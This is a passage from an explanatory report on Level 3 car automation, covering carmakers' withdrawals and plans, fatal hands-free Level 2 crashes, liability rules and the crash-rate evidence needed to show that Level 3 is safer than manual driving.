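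Level 3 spreads slowly because approval under UN Regulation 157 is not enough by itself. Each country must also write the rules into its national law, and S&P Global says only a few have done so, such as Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany. Manufacturers therefore have to recover their development costs from a small market.

Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Maserati and Fiat, never sold its Level 3 system. In February 2025 it announced that the system, a version of its AutoDrive software, was ready for deployment. It worked at up to 60 km/h, with a possible later increase to 95 km/h, and S&P Global (2025) expected it to appear first in the Jeep Wagoneer. Six months later the company confirmed that it had not launched the system and said that the market for it was limited.

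Reuters' *Exclusive-Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) cites three people familiar with the programme, who said Stellantis shelved it because of high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand. They did not expect the company to deploy the system, but Stellantis said it was available and ready. Reuters doesn't describe the technological challenges. They could have included safety problems, but they could just as well have been sensors that rarely let the system switch on. Stellantis' sales were also falling, which put pressure on every expensive project.

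Honda's case is the least informative because the company leased only 100 Legends with Traffic Jam Pilot, which looks more like a trial than an attempt to find a market. It has since stopped making the Legend.

### What an hour of reading costs

The narrow limits that make the handover easier also leave owners few chances to use a feature they have paid for.

The option's cost per hour of use depends heavily on how often the driver meets suitable conditions. If the commuter with the book spends 20 minutes in a jam on each of 440 trips a year, the system frees roughly 147 hours a year. Over five years, a €6,000 option then costs about €8 per hour. If darkness, rain and roadworks rule out half of those trips, the hourly cost doubles to about €16. An owner who meets a suitable jam once a week, for ten minutes, pays about €138 per hour.

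Many S-Class owners would probably consider the system good value at €8, but almost none would at €138. It therefore suits people who can afford a luxury saloon and who sit in heavy traffic twice a day, in daylight, on a suitable motorway. There may not be many of them, and some don't need the system because they have chauffeurs.

A manufacturer can attract more buyers by letting the system drive faster, at night and in the rain, but this makes the handover to the driver harder and an automatic stop more dangerous.

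However, wider limits could also make handovers less frequent, replacing many mild ones with a few planned ones. A system limited to 60 km/h has to hand over every time a jam clears, which could be three times an hour on a commute. A system that works at any motorway speed might drive for two hours and hand over once, at an exit planned from the start of the trip.

Sudden handovers, such as those caused by a cloudburst, are the danger. They would be rarer than handovers at the end of a jam but would happen at up to 130 km/h. A faster system is safer per hour of driving only if it cuts the number of handovers by a larger factor than it raises the average risk of each. We can't tell from the systems sold so far whether that is possible, because none has driven faster than 95 km/h.

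### General Motors plans for motorway speeds

Carmakers are aiming their next systems at this larger market. Sam Abuelsamid of the research firm Telemetry told the Associated Press that a whole group of companies is targeting 2028 for systems that work at highway speeds and on more roads. He said drivers will be more willing to pay once they can look away, because that gives them back some of their time (St. John and Householder, *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, 2026).

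General Motors (GM) plans to launch eyes-off driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV. In October 2026 it said it would extend the feature to its pickups and other large SUVs, but gave no date. Claims Journal's *GM Targets ‘Eyes-Off’ Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) attributes the appeal to profit margins, which are about 10% on vehicles but can be 30% to 40% on software services. GM also sells far more pickups than electric Cadillacs, so it could spread the cost of development over many more buyers than Mercedes or BMW had.

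It is unclear whether GM's system will be Level 3. Mobility Engineering Tech's *GM Announces SAE Level 3 Autonomy and SDV Technology* described the original October 2025 plan as Level 3. A year later, GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) takes the remark from The Drive. Anderson said that there is a gap between systems that need a ready human and those that don't, and that GM intends to skip it.

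Yet GM's web page *Autonomous Driving* states that with the eyes-off system a driver "must remain alert to take back control of the vehicle if requested". That is close to the definition of a fallback-ready user. The page may be older than Anderson's remark, and GM may have changed the design. The system is not officially Level 3, since SAE International leaves the choice of level to the manufacturer. But all the arguments about Level 3 will apply to the finished car if it relies on its driver to respond when it can't reach a safe state alone.

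GM is studying the handover from car to driver. Hundreds of volunteers have driven real cars inside its simulator in Michigan. Researchers track the volunteers' eyes and heart rate and measure how many seconds they need to take full control. GM has them play the mobile game Candy Crush to absorb their attention. Maureen August, a senior manager in GM's research division, told St. John and Householder that the alert must come early enough for the driver to take over if needed. She also doesn't want drivers to take over when the car can cope. A driver who grabs the wheel too soon could cause a crash the car would have avoided.

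Walford reports that GM's test vehicles have lidar and duplicate steering, braking and electrical power, so GM still uses the expensive parts. *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM* (Harber, 2026) describes the company's plan to widen the system's limits one step at a time. GM will also need permission from individual states, and Walford reports that only a few, including California and Nevada, currently allow eyes-off driving.

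### Volkswagen and the Chinese approvals

Volkswagen, Audi's parent company, is trying again, this time in China. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it had a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). This system is officially Level 3, but the permit covers testing and data collection, not sales. Volkswagen is developing it through Carizon, a joint venture between its software subsidiary and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics.

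Volkswagen's target has become slightly less definite. In July the company aimed to deliver Level 3 capabilities in the second half of 2027, according to China Daily's *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027* (2026). Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* interpreted this as delivery in customers' cars. In October Volkswagen spoke of having the technology ready by 2027. The two statements are compatible, but having the technology ready doesn't guarantee a launch, and Stellantis also had a system that was ready for deployment.

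The cars in Changan's and BAIC's pilot fleets are officially Level 3 too, though their approvals are conditional. China's new compulsory safety standards make it clearer what other companies have to build, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The approvals show that regulators in the world's largest car market think Level 3 is worth trying under supervision, but reveal little about demand, because private customers are not yet choosing whether to pay for it.

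### Demand, cost and safety

The withdrawals are good evidence that few people wanted a slow, fair-weather Level 3 system at around €6,000, but much weaker evidence about Level 3 in general. Nobody has yet offered customers an eyes-off system that works at 130 km/h, or one for the same price as BMW's Level 2 package.

Cost is harder to separate from safety. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes could turn its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 system mainly by adding duplicate steering, braking and power systems. These duplicates are safety equipment, so a carmaker that calls Level 3 too expensive is partly objecting to the cost of making it safe. Critics could fairly conclude that a safe Level 3 car was not a viable product in 2026, but not that one can't be built. Viability may also improve, since S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better computing to help later systems.

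The way the German companies withdrew is more informative about safety than what they said. Both dropped Level 3 when they revised a model, which is when carmakers normally reconsider expensive options. If they had found a serious defect, they would more likely have issued a recall or a software update to disable the system in existing cars. S&P Global judges that the early systems "work technically but are commercially unsustainable", though a system can work technically even if nobody has measured its crash rate.

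The companies may have private data on failed takeovers that made the decision to stop easier. Nothing public suggests this, but their stated reasons don't rule it out, because they could cite weak sales without mentioning the data.

Mercedes and BMW are withdrawing Level 3 from slow motorway traffic, where the handover to the driver is easiest, before their cars have driven far enough to show how well owners manage it. If Mercedes returns with a system that works at 130 km/h, it will have to show that drivers can manage a harder handover, with little public evidence about the easier one.

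## Is hands-free Level 2 a safer compromise than Level 3?

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have dropped Level 3 from their flagship saloons and now rely on Level 2 systems. A hands-free version could be a sensible compromise, because the car does most of the tiring work and the driver should already be looking if something goes wrong. It is safer than Level 3 only if drivers do watch the road and the car doesn't leave them too many mistakes to catch.

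### A stopped lorry

Suppose a lorry has broken down in a motorway lane and a car is approaching it with its automation on.

A Level 2 car may brake for a stationary lorry, but the definition of Level 2 doesn't require it to brake or to warn the driver that it won't. Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the driver is supposed to notice the problem and step in. That means seeing the lorry, realising it is stationary, working out that the car isn't going to stop, and acting in time. Because the car often brakes for obstacles, the driver may wait to see whether it will this time and use up the remaining distance.

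If a lorry is blocking its lane, a Level 3 car has to stop or change lanes by itself while the driver reads. If it stops and can't get round the lorry, it might then prompt the driver to take over.

| Situation | Hands-free Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the lorry and can stop | Car brakes, and the driver checks that it does | Car brakes, and the person can keep reading |
| The car stops but cannot get past | Driver takes over, perhaps without a request | Person takes over after a request |
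| The car does not recognise the lorry | Driver must notice it and act | Car probably hits it |

A Level 2 design depends on the driver to catch problems the car has missed. A Level 3 design has very little protection against these problems and mostly depends on the person to respond to ones the car has already detected.

The protection a Level 2 driver provides depends on how well they watch. In the TU Dresden experiment with unannounced errors, people who only had to watch failed less often than people using a tablet, but they still failed often. Suppose a Level 2 driver who is watching fails to correct 40% of the car's unannounced errors, and a Level 3 driver who is reading fails to correct 80%. Ignoring failed handovers, the Level 3 car would then have no more crashes than the Level 2 car if it made at most half as many of these errors. A competent Level 3 system might well manage that,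 since a Level 2 system doesn't have to be able to drive safely alone.

### What the current systems do

Ford's BlueCruise works hands-free at up to 80 mph (129 km/h) on limited-access roads that Ford has selected and mapped. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. In the version described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a driver who looks away for five seconds gets an alert. If they keep looking away, the car adds a continuous sound and a signal they can feel, then brakes to 10 km/h or a stop. So a Level 2 car can respond to an inattentive driver, though the definition of Level 2 doesn't require the camera or the braking.

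General Motors has sold a similar system, Super Cruise, since 2017. St. John and Householder report that it is available on more than 630,000 "roads" in the United States and Canada. They probably mean miles of road.

Other Level 2 systems are designed to drive an entire trip while the driver supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving navigates, turns, changes lanes and parks, according to the company's description in Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Mercedes's Drive Assist Pro, which replaces Level 3 in the revised S-Class, is meant for complex city traffic. WardsAuto reports that it lacks the full set of duplicate parts that Level 3 needs, so the driver is the backup.

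Carmakers like to call such systems "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", although SAE International prohibits the plus signs. Koopman notes that a car could cross the United States without its driver ever intervening and still be Level 2, because the level depends on whether the manufacturer intends somebody to supervise it.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, with its hands-free BlueCruise system on, when it hit a Honda stopped in its lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision, and the Honda's driver died.

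The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds before the crash. That is more time than a Level 3 driver ordinarily gets after a takeover request. Another motorist had just swerved around the Honda. But the Ford's driver told police he had been checking the central screen for directions to a charging station.

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer. A driver could therefore look away for almost five seconds at a time, watching the road for only about 4% of the trip, and never get an alert.

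The system did detect two longer lapses, and sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and so watched the road for at most about half of that time. The Gothenburg drivers, who were free to read, watched the road for a median of 41% of the time. This Level 2 driver seems to have been about as disengaged as a typical Level 3 user, but in a car that was not required to respond to the Honda. The last 30 seconds before a crash are not a fair sample of anyone's driving, but they show that a camera and an instruction to watch the road do not guarantee a watchful driver.

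The car's limits mattered just as much. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary cars, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect radar and cameras of that generation to reach the confidence level needed to trigger it in such conditions. The owner's manual mentioned neither limit specifically. A driver who had seen BlueCruise brake for stationary queues at lower speeds had little reason to suspect that it would not brake this time.

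Eight days later, another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m., killing their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and perhaps cannabis, and was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, but its single photograph showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. Every time, the system classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen.

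The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, and asked Ford to build monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Such monitoring already exists. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gives top ratings only to systems that react when the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver in San Antonio would have exceeded that limit. It is less clear whether another alert would have helped him, since he had already had two.

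Better emergency braking might do more. From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Above that speed, the brakes only have to activate. The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. Research it cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. Emergency braking works whether or not anyone is watching, so as it improves, a Level 2 car depends less on its driver.

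### What the crash figures can show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The NTSB reports that the Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates, and that the institute considers these systems a convenience rather than a safety feature. The newest cars in the study were from 2019, so the result may not hold for hands-free systems such as BlueCruise or Super Cruise. But it does undermine the assumption that a driver supervising Level 2 must be safer than a driver with good emergency braking.

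The federal crash reports are much harder to interpret. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes in which a Level 2 system had been on, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, three of them fatal. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. The NTSB thinks these crashes are probably underreported, so the totals partly reflect how good each company is at finding out about crashes.

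In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after reports of mistakes that drivers have to catch, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to Xinhua, the agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. No Level 3 system on sale drives through junctions. Level 2 works in more places, which is one of its main attractions, but this also gives the driver more kinds of error to watch for.

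*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a more recent crash that killed a man, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further cases found in federal filings. A system can be on during a crash without having caused it, and the companies' redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

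Almost no comparable figures exist for Level 3. Espeland counted 1,493 US crashes involving more highly automated vehicles up to June 2025, and listed only four of the vehicles as Level 3 prototypes. So few Level 3 cars are on American roads that this count can't show which level is safer.

### Is a watching driver closer to ready?

A Level 2 driver who is actually watching the road already knows about the motorcycle in the blind spot, while a takeover warning cannot guarantee that a Level 3 driver will. This awareness matters most at high speed, where a Level 3 handover is hardest.

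Level 2 requires drivers to keep watching the road, which is hard to sustain. Google's volunteers looked away despite signing a promise to pay attention, and NTSB cites several studies in which drivers used phones and screens more, or looked away for longer, with Level 2 on than when driving manually. If a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that anyone would be ready to brake when it drives through the next one. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) describes his own crash in a Tesla as a case of this complacency.

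Complacency is a problem at Level 3 too, but a Level 3 user only has to notice an alarm, while a Level 2 driver who has mentally tuned out may not get one. Koopman writes that people in that state can take tens of seconds to regain awareness of the road, but a normal drive can turn into a fatal crash within about ten seconds.

Drivers may also misunderstand what they have bought. In an insurance institute survey that the NTSB cites, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving.

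Designers can try to prevent this by making the system easier to supervise. Koopman prefers limits that drivers can see. A car that ignores all traffic lights may be less dangerous than one that stops at most of them, because its driver knows who is responsible for stopping. Research that NTSB cites also suggests that drivers stay more involved when they share the steering with the car, as Abbink argued. A hands-free system can't use shared steering, one of the better ways to keep a driver's attention, so it has to rely on the camera.

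In slow motorway traffic, Level 3 is probably the safer design. People are likely to look away in either car, and the Level 3 car has to drive safely when they do. At 130 km/h the choice is much less clear. An attentive Level 2 driver could prevent crashes that a Level 3 user would not see coming, but the monitoring in the two Fords failed to keep their drivers attentive. Stricter monitoring should help, but drivers may not think the system is worth paying for if it alerts them after every few glances at the map.

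### Who is responsible for a crash?

A Level 2 driver is normally responsible for the whole trip, even while the car steers. Newsday reported that the driver in Philadelphia was later charged with DUI homicide, and the case was still pending at the time of the report. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman discuss two earlier prosecutions in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). A Tesla owner pleaded no contest to a homicide charge after a fatal crash with Autopilot on, and the safety driver of an Uber test car pleaded guilty to a felony after another death. In both cases, prosecutors held the person ultimately responsible even though the automation had been steering and braking.

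At Level 3, responsibility should pass to the manufacturer when the system starts driving and return to the person after the handover. Widen and Koopman warn that labeling a system Level 3 does not guarantee this. Where no law settles the question, an American court could still hold the person criminally liable for what the car did while they were reading.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court would find the Computer Driver negligent if the automation had driven less carefully than an attentive, sober person would have in the same circumstances. Since software has no money, somebody else would have to pay, most obviously the manufacturer. This is simpler for victims than proving that a product was defective, which may require experts to find a fault in the software. A companion video, *Defining a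 Computer Driver for Automated Vehicle Accountability*, applies the same framework to Level 2, so that either the computer or the person has a defined duty of care at every moment.

### The seconds after a takeover request

The hardest cases arise during the handover. Suppose the commuter hears the chime, takes the wheel four seconds later and, after another three seconds, hits a motorcycle in the next lane. The commuter was steering but had been watching the road for perhaps only five seconds.

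Widen and Koopman ask whether the driver becomes liable as soon as the car signals them to take over or only after a grace period, such as the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157. They also ask what happens if ten seconds isn't enough because the car has put the driver in a position from which no reasonable person could recover. Finally, they ask whether the manufacturer is criminally liable if the driver isn't, and give the example of an automated car that runs a red light and kills someone without ever alerting the driver to take over.

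On the first question, German law sets a standard of conduct rather than a fixed number of seconds. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, lets drivers turn away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system issues a request or when it should be obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. The system must give enough notice. A court would therefore have to decide whether the commuter's four seconds were reasonable, and a driver who ignored an obvious fault could be liable even without a request. The victim can claim compensation without waiting for that decision, because the car's keeper is liable regardless of fault and compulsory insurance covers this.

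Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised system is driving. After the system asks them to take over, the immunity lasts until they take control or a set transition period ends, whichever comes first. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates victims of a crash that the car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

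The British rule is clearer, but it gives people an odd incentive to delay taking control, because a commuter who takes the wheel after four seconds loses the immunity sooner than one who keeps reading until the period ends. Neither country protects people from fault for a fixed period after they take control.

Koopman and Widen would define a part of the takeover period in which, as a matter of law, the person cannot be contributorily negligent. The Gothenburg results support the idea, because drivers there took control before they were watching the road normally again. A protected period would also remove an incentive for manufacturers to make the car request a takeover whenever a crash looked likely, whether or not the person could do anything about it. Such requests could reduce a company's liability if responsibility passed to the person as soon as the takeover alert sounded. The drawback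 is that a driver who took over and then did something reckless might escape blame, unless the law made an exception.

### Does liability make cars safer?

Manufacturers of Level 2 cars are sometimes held liable for crashes. The legal scholar Burke Robertson (2024) argues that when drivers trust the system too much and react too late, the carmaker is likely to face primary liability, perhaps reduced by the driver's share of the fault. In 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, although the driver had been pressing the accelerator. Tesla had to pay $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). It then settled several other cases and stopped using the name Autopilot.

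The company clearly took notice of the verdict, but a new name may correct some drivers' expectations without changing how the car monitors them. A manufacturer that pays only a share of the damages also has less incentive to improve that monitoring than one that pays all of them. Suppose better monitoring costs $60 per car and prevents $100 of crash damage. A manufacturer that pays for a third of the damage saves $33, so it loses $27 on the improvement, while one that pays for all of it gains $40. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but only in the few cases that reach a jury.

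Level 3 should encourage safer design, since the manufacturer can expect to pay for more of the harm its system does than at Level 2. But that liability also gives companies a reason to avoid Level 3. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" in the United States, where many state laws on automated vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards. A company can build a car that drives almost everywhere by itself, declare that a person is supervising it, and avoid both the rules and much of the blame. Koopman would close the loophole by regulating such cars according to what they do. Without such a change, stricter liability for Level 3 could push carmakers towards systems that are just as capable but leave the driver responsible.

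Liability also depends on evidence of what the car was doing. In the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB and the police needed Ford's help to establish that the system was on. One of the San Antonio car's recorders saved no data about the crash. Since July 2024 the European Union has required new cars to record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. The United States has no such requirement, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider one.

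## What evidence could show whether Level 3 is safer than manual driving?

A crash recorder can show whether the system was on in a single crash. Showing that Level 3 is safer than manual driving takes crash rates, and a simple test sets out which ones. Level 3 lowers the number of crashes if

*e* + *hq* < *m*

where *e* is the number of crashes per mile while the system drives, *h* is the number of handovers per mile, *q* is the chance that a handover causes a crash, and *m* is the number of crashes per mile when people drive the same roads by hand in the same conditions.

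Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in motorway jams and the system has 0.5, excluding those caused by handovers. Level 3 is then safer only if handovers cause fewer than 1.5 crashes per million miles. A car that hands over every 5 miles, roughly the length of a 20-minute jam, does so 200,000 times in a million miles, so *q*, the chance that a handover causes a crash, must be below 7.5 in a million. If the car hands over only once every 10,000 miles, *q* need only be below 1.5%.

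| Distance between handovers | Handovers per million miles | *q* must be below | If handover crashes do five times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 200,000 | 7.5 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| 100 miles | 10,000 | 150 in a million | 30 in a million |
| 10,000 miles | 100 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The last column adjusts for severity, since a bump in a queue and a collision at 60 mph each count as one crash. A handover at the end of a jam comes just as traffic speeds up, so a crash at that point can be more severe. If the average handover crash does five times as much harm as other crashes, the limit on *q* falls to a fifth of its value. A system could therefore reduce the number of crashes and still injure more people.

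A real car has both mild and urgent handovers, so the crashes from each must be added together. Suppose a mild handover happens every 5 miles and one in a million causes a crash, while an urgent one happens every 10,000 miles and one in a hundred causes a crash. Per million miles, mild handovers then cause 0.2 crashes and urgent ones cause 1.0. Adding the system's own 0.5 gives a total of 1.7. Level 3 passes the test, but urgent handovers cause five times as many crashes as mild ones despite being 2,000 times rarer, which an average over all handovers would not show.

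*q* covers only crashes the handover causes. Someone driving manually at 60 mph covers two-thirds of a mile in 40 seconds. At 2 crashes per million miles, they have a 1.3-in-a-million chance of crashing in that time even without a handover. A study that attributed every crash in the 40 seconds after a handover to the handover would overstate *q* by that much, which is more than a sixth of the limit for a car that hands over every 5 miles.

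### Why a clean record proves little

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of having none in *n* miles is exp(−*rn*). This chance drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule works when counting deaths instead of crashes, or handovers instead of miles.

If a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million miles. Potter (2026) reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the US rate was 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. The fleet's record is therefore compatible with a death rate 29 times the national average. The record is also unremarkable, since average American drivers would have a 90% chance of covering the same distance without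 a death.

Bringing the upper bound down to the national rate would take 294 million miles with no deaths, or about 465 million with one. A fleet that matched Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would fall short. The full-year rate for 2025 was slightly higher, at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which would cut the distance with no deaths to 273 million miles. The distance would be far longer in Britain, where there are far fewer deaths per mile.

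These distances are valid only if crashes are independent and the car stays the same. Koopman and Widen (2024) question both assumptions in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. One faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company withdrew it, whereas human drivers rarely all start making the same mistake at once. Updates also make it unclear whether miles driven with last year's software should count.

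Under the rule, researchers could show that *q* is below 1.5% for urgent handovers with about 200 of them without a crash, which a test track could provide. The 33 successful takeovers on the Gothenburg track rule out only failure rates above about 9%. Showing that *q* is below 7.5 in a million for mild handovers would take 400,000 of them without a crash, and only cars in everyday use could supply that many.

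### Choosing a fair comparison

The national death rate includes deaths on country roads, in snow, and in crashes involving drunk drivers or old cars with worn tyres. A system that works only in motorway jams in clear weather avoids most of these risks, so it would look safe compared with the national average even if it drove no better than its owner. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania, where the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the state's turnpike. A car with no automation that never left the turnpike could therefore have about a fifth of the death rate of cars on those roads.

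The car also affects the comparison, because new models with Level 3 have good emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that have 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet entirely because of emergency braking, even though turning on the automation makes each car somewhat more dangerous. They call this a risk subsidy. They also cite an analysis which estimated that, after adjustment, early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, even though their cars did much better than the national fleet.

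The right comparison for *m* is therefore the same car model, with the same emergency braking, driven by hand in the same kind of jam. The choice of drivers is less obvious. Leaving out drunk and distracted drivers sets a stricter standard, which is reasonable for a regulator deciding what to approve. UN News reports that new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. But finding out whether Level 3 will reduce crashes requires comparing it with the drivers it would replace, including those who text in traffic.

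### Who uses it, and when

People who pay several thousand euros for Level 3 are unlikely to be typical drivers, so comparing their crash rate with other drivers' could mislead. Comparing each owner's crashes with the system on and off keeps the driver and the car the same, but not the driving conditions. A cautious owner might switch it on in a calm queue and take over when a lorry starts to drift, as some of the Dutch driving assessors did unprompted. The system also hands control back to the driver at roadworks. More of the hard miles therefore count as manual, which makes Level 3 look safer than it is.

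Counting crashes only while the system is on has a similar effect. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyses US crashes of highly automated vehicles, some of which had a safety driver on board. In rear-end and sideswipe crashes, the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in 15 of 690 cases when the system was still driving, and in 14 of 45 when the safety driver had deliberately switched it off in the 30 seconds before the crash. Safety drivers take over when they see trouble coming, so this doesn't show that the takeovers caused the crashes. But a count limited to crashes with the system on would have missed nearly half of the cases in which the automated vehicle hit the other one.

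Near misses build up much faster than crashes. A Level 3 car could record hard braking, lane drift and very small gaps to other vehicles in the minute after each handover, along with every takeover request the driver ignored. These records are hard to interpret, because a driver who brakes hard after looking up from a book may be preventing a collision or panicking at a harmless scene. Near misses are good evidence only if the drivers who have more of them also have more crashes. Koopman and Widen have the same doubt about using minor crashes to predict deaths.

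The formula leaves out how Level 3 affects a person's manual driving. Owners might lose skill, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would, or get into the habit of looking away. Suppose someone drives 2,000 miles a year with Level 3 and 8,000 by hand, and Level 3 prevents 0.3 crashes per million miles, as in the example with 1.7 crashes instead of 2. An increase of less than 4% in the driver's crash rate by hand, from 2 per million miles to 2.075, would cancel this benefit and be too small for drivers to notice in their own driving.

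### What American regulators collect

The US crash reporting order, with its 30-second window, covers Levels 2 to 5. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) sets out the current thresholds. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. At Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious Level 3 to 5 crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA has asked for permission to continue the scheme for another three years.

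Companies must report less serious crashes for Level 3 cars but not for Level 2 cars, so comparing the number of reported crashes is misleading. If a Level 3 car and a Level 2 car had identical crashes, including some less serious ones, the Level 3 car would have more reported crashes.

The reports could reveal a dangerous pattern, such as several cars hitting stopped lorries within seconds of a handover, and NHTSA collects them mainly for that purpose. However, none of the four numbers in the formula can be calculated from them. The reports do not include the distances or the count of successful handovers needed to calculate *e*, *h* and *q*, and the scheme does not cover manual driving. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the written account of a crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, which may be the two most useful parts of a report on a Level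 3 crash.

Wiacek used the same 1,493 crashes as Espeland, a colleague at NHTSA. Nearly all involved Level 4 or 5 vehicles, mostly robotaxis in cities. By 2025, 89% of the crashes of cars and other light vehicles involved a vehicle with no safety driver, and in about 60% of crashes with the system on, the automated vehicle was standing still. These data are useful for studying how people run into stationary robotaxis, but they provide almost no evidence about a commuter taking over on a motorway. Espeland states that the analysis makes no safety claims.

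### What the UN rules add

The records required by UN Regulation 157 are closer to the data needed. The car must keep a time-stamped log of events such as activations, takeover requests and minimal risk manoeuvres, and the manufacturer must report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. With the logs from a whole fleet, a researcher could work out how often each kind of handover happens and how often drivers fail to respond. But the regulation does not require anyone to publish fleet totals.

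A broader regulation will soon apply alongside it. The UN forum approved these global rules in June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) lists them as number 185. They were not yet in force in early December. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, expected them to take effect in January 2027. UN News had suggested they would take effect about a month after the vote, but January fits better with the six months that countries have to object under the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules.

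Hua and colleagues wrote that the draft of the new regulation covered Level 3 and above, though news reports describe it as a regulation for fully autonomous cars. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement and voted for an identical text under a 1998 agreement. That vote does not by itself bind American carmakers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives notice of why.

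The new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the system is safe, and on monitoring the cars in use. The January draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). What they report will depend largely on the accompanying guidance, which contains reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as critical. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft, and a vote is due in March 2027. Regulators will be able to calculate most of the formula if the templates cover miles driven and takeover requests issued as well as incidents, but templates that cover only incidents will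 leave the same gap as in the American reports.

### Is fewer crashes enough?

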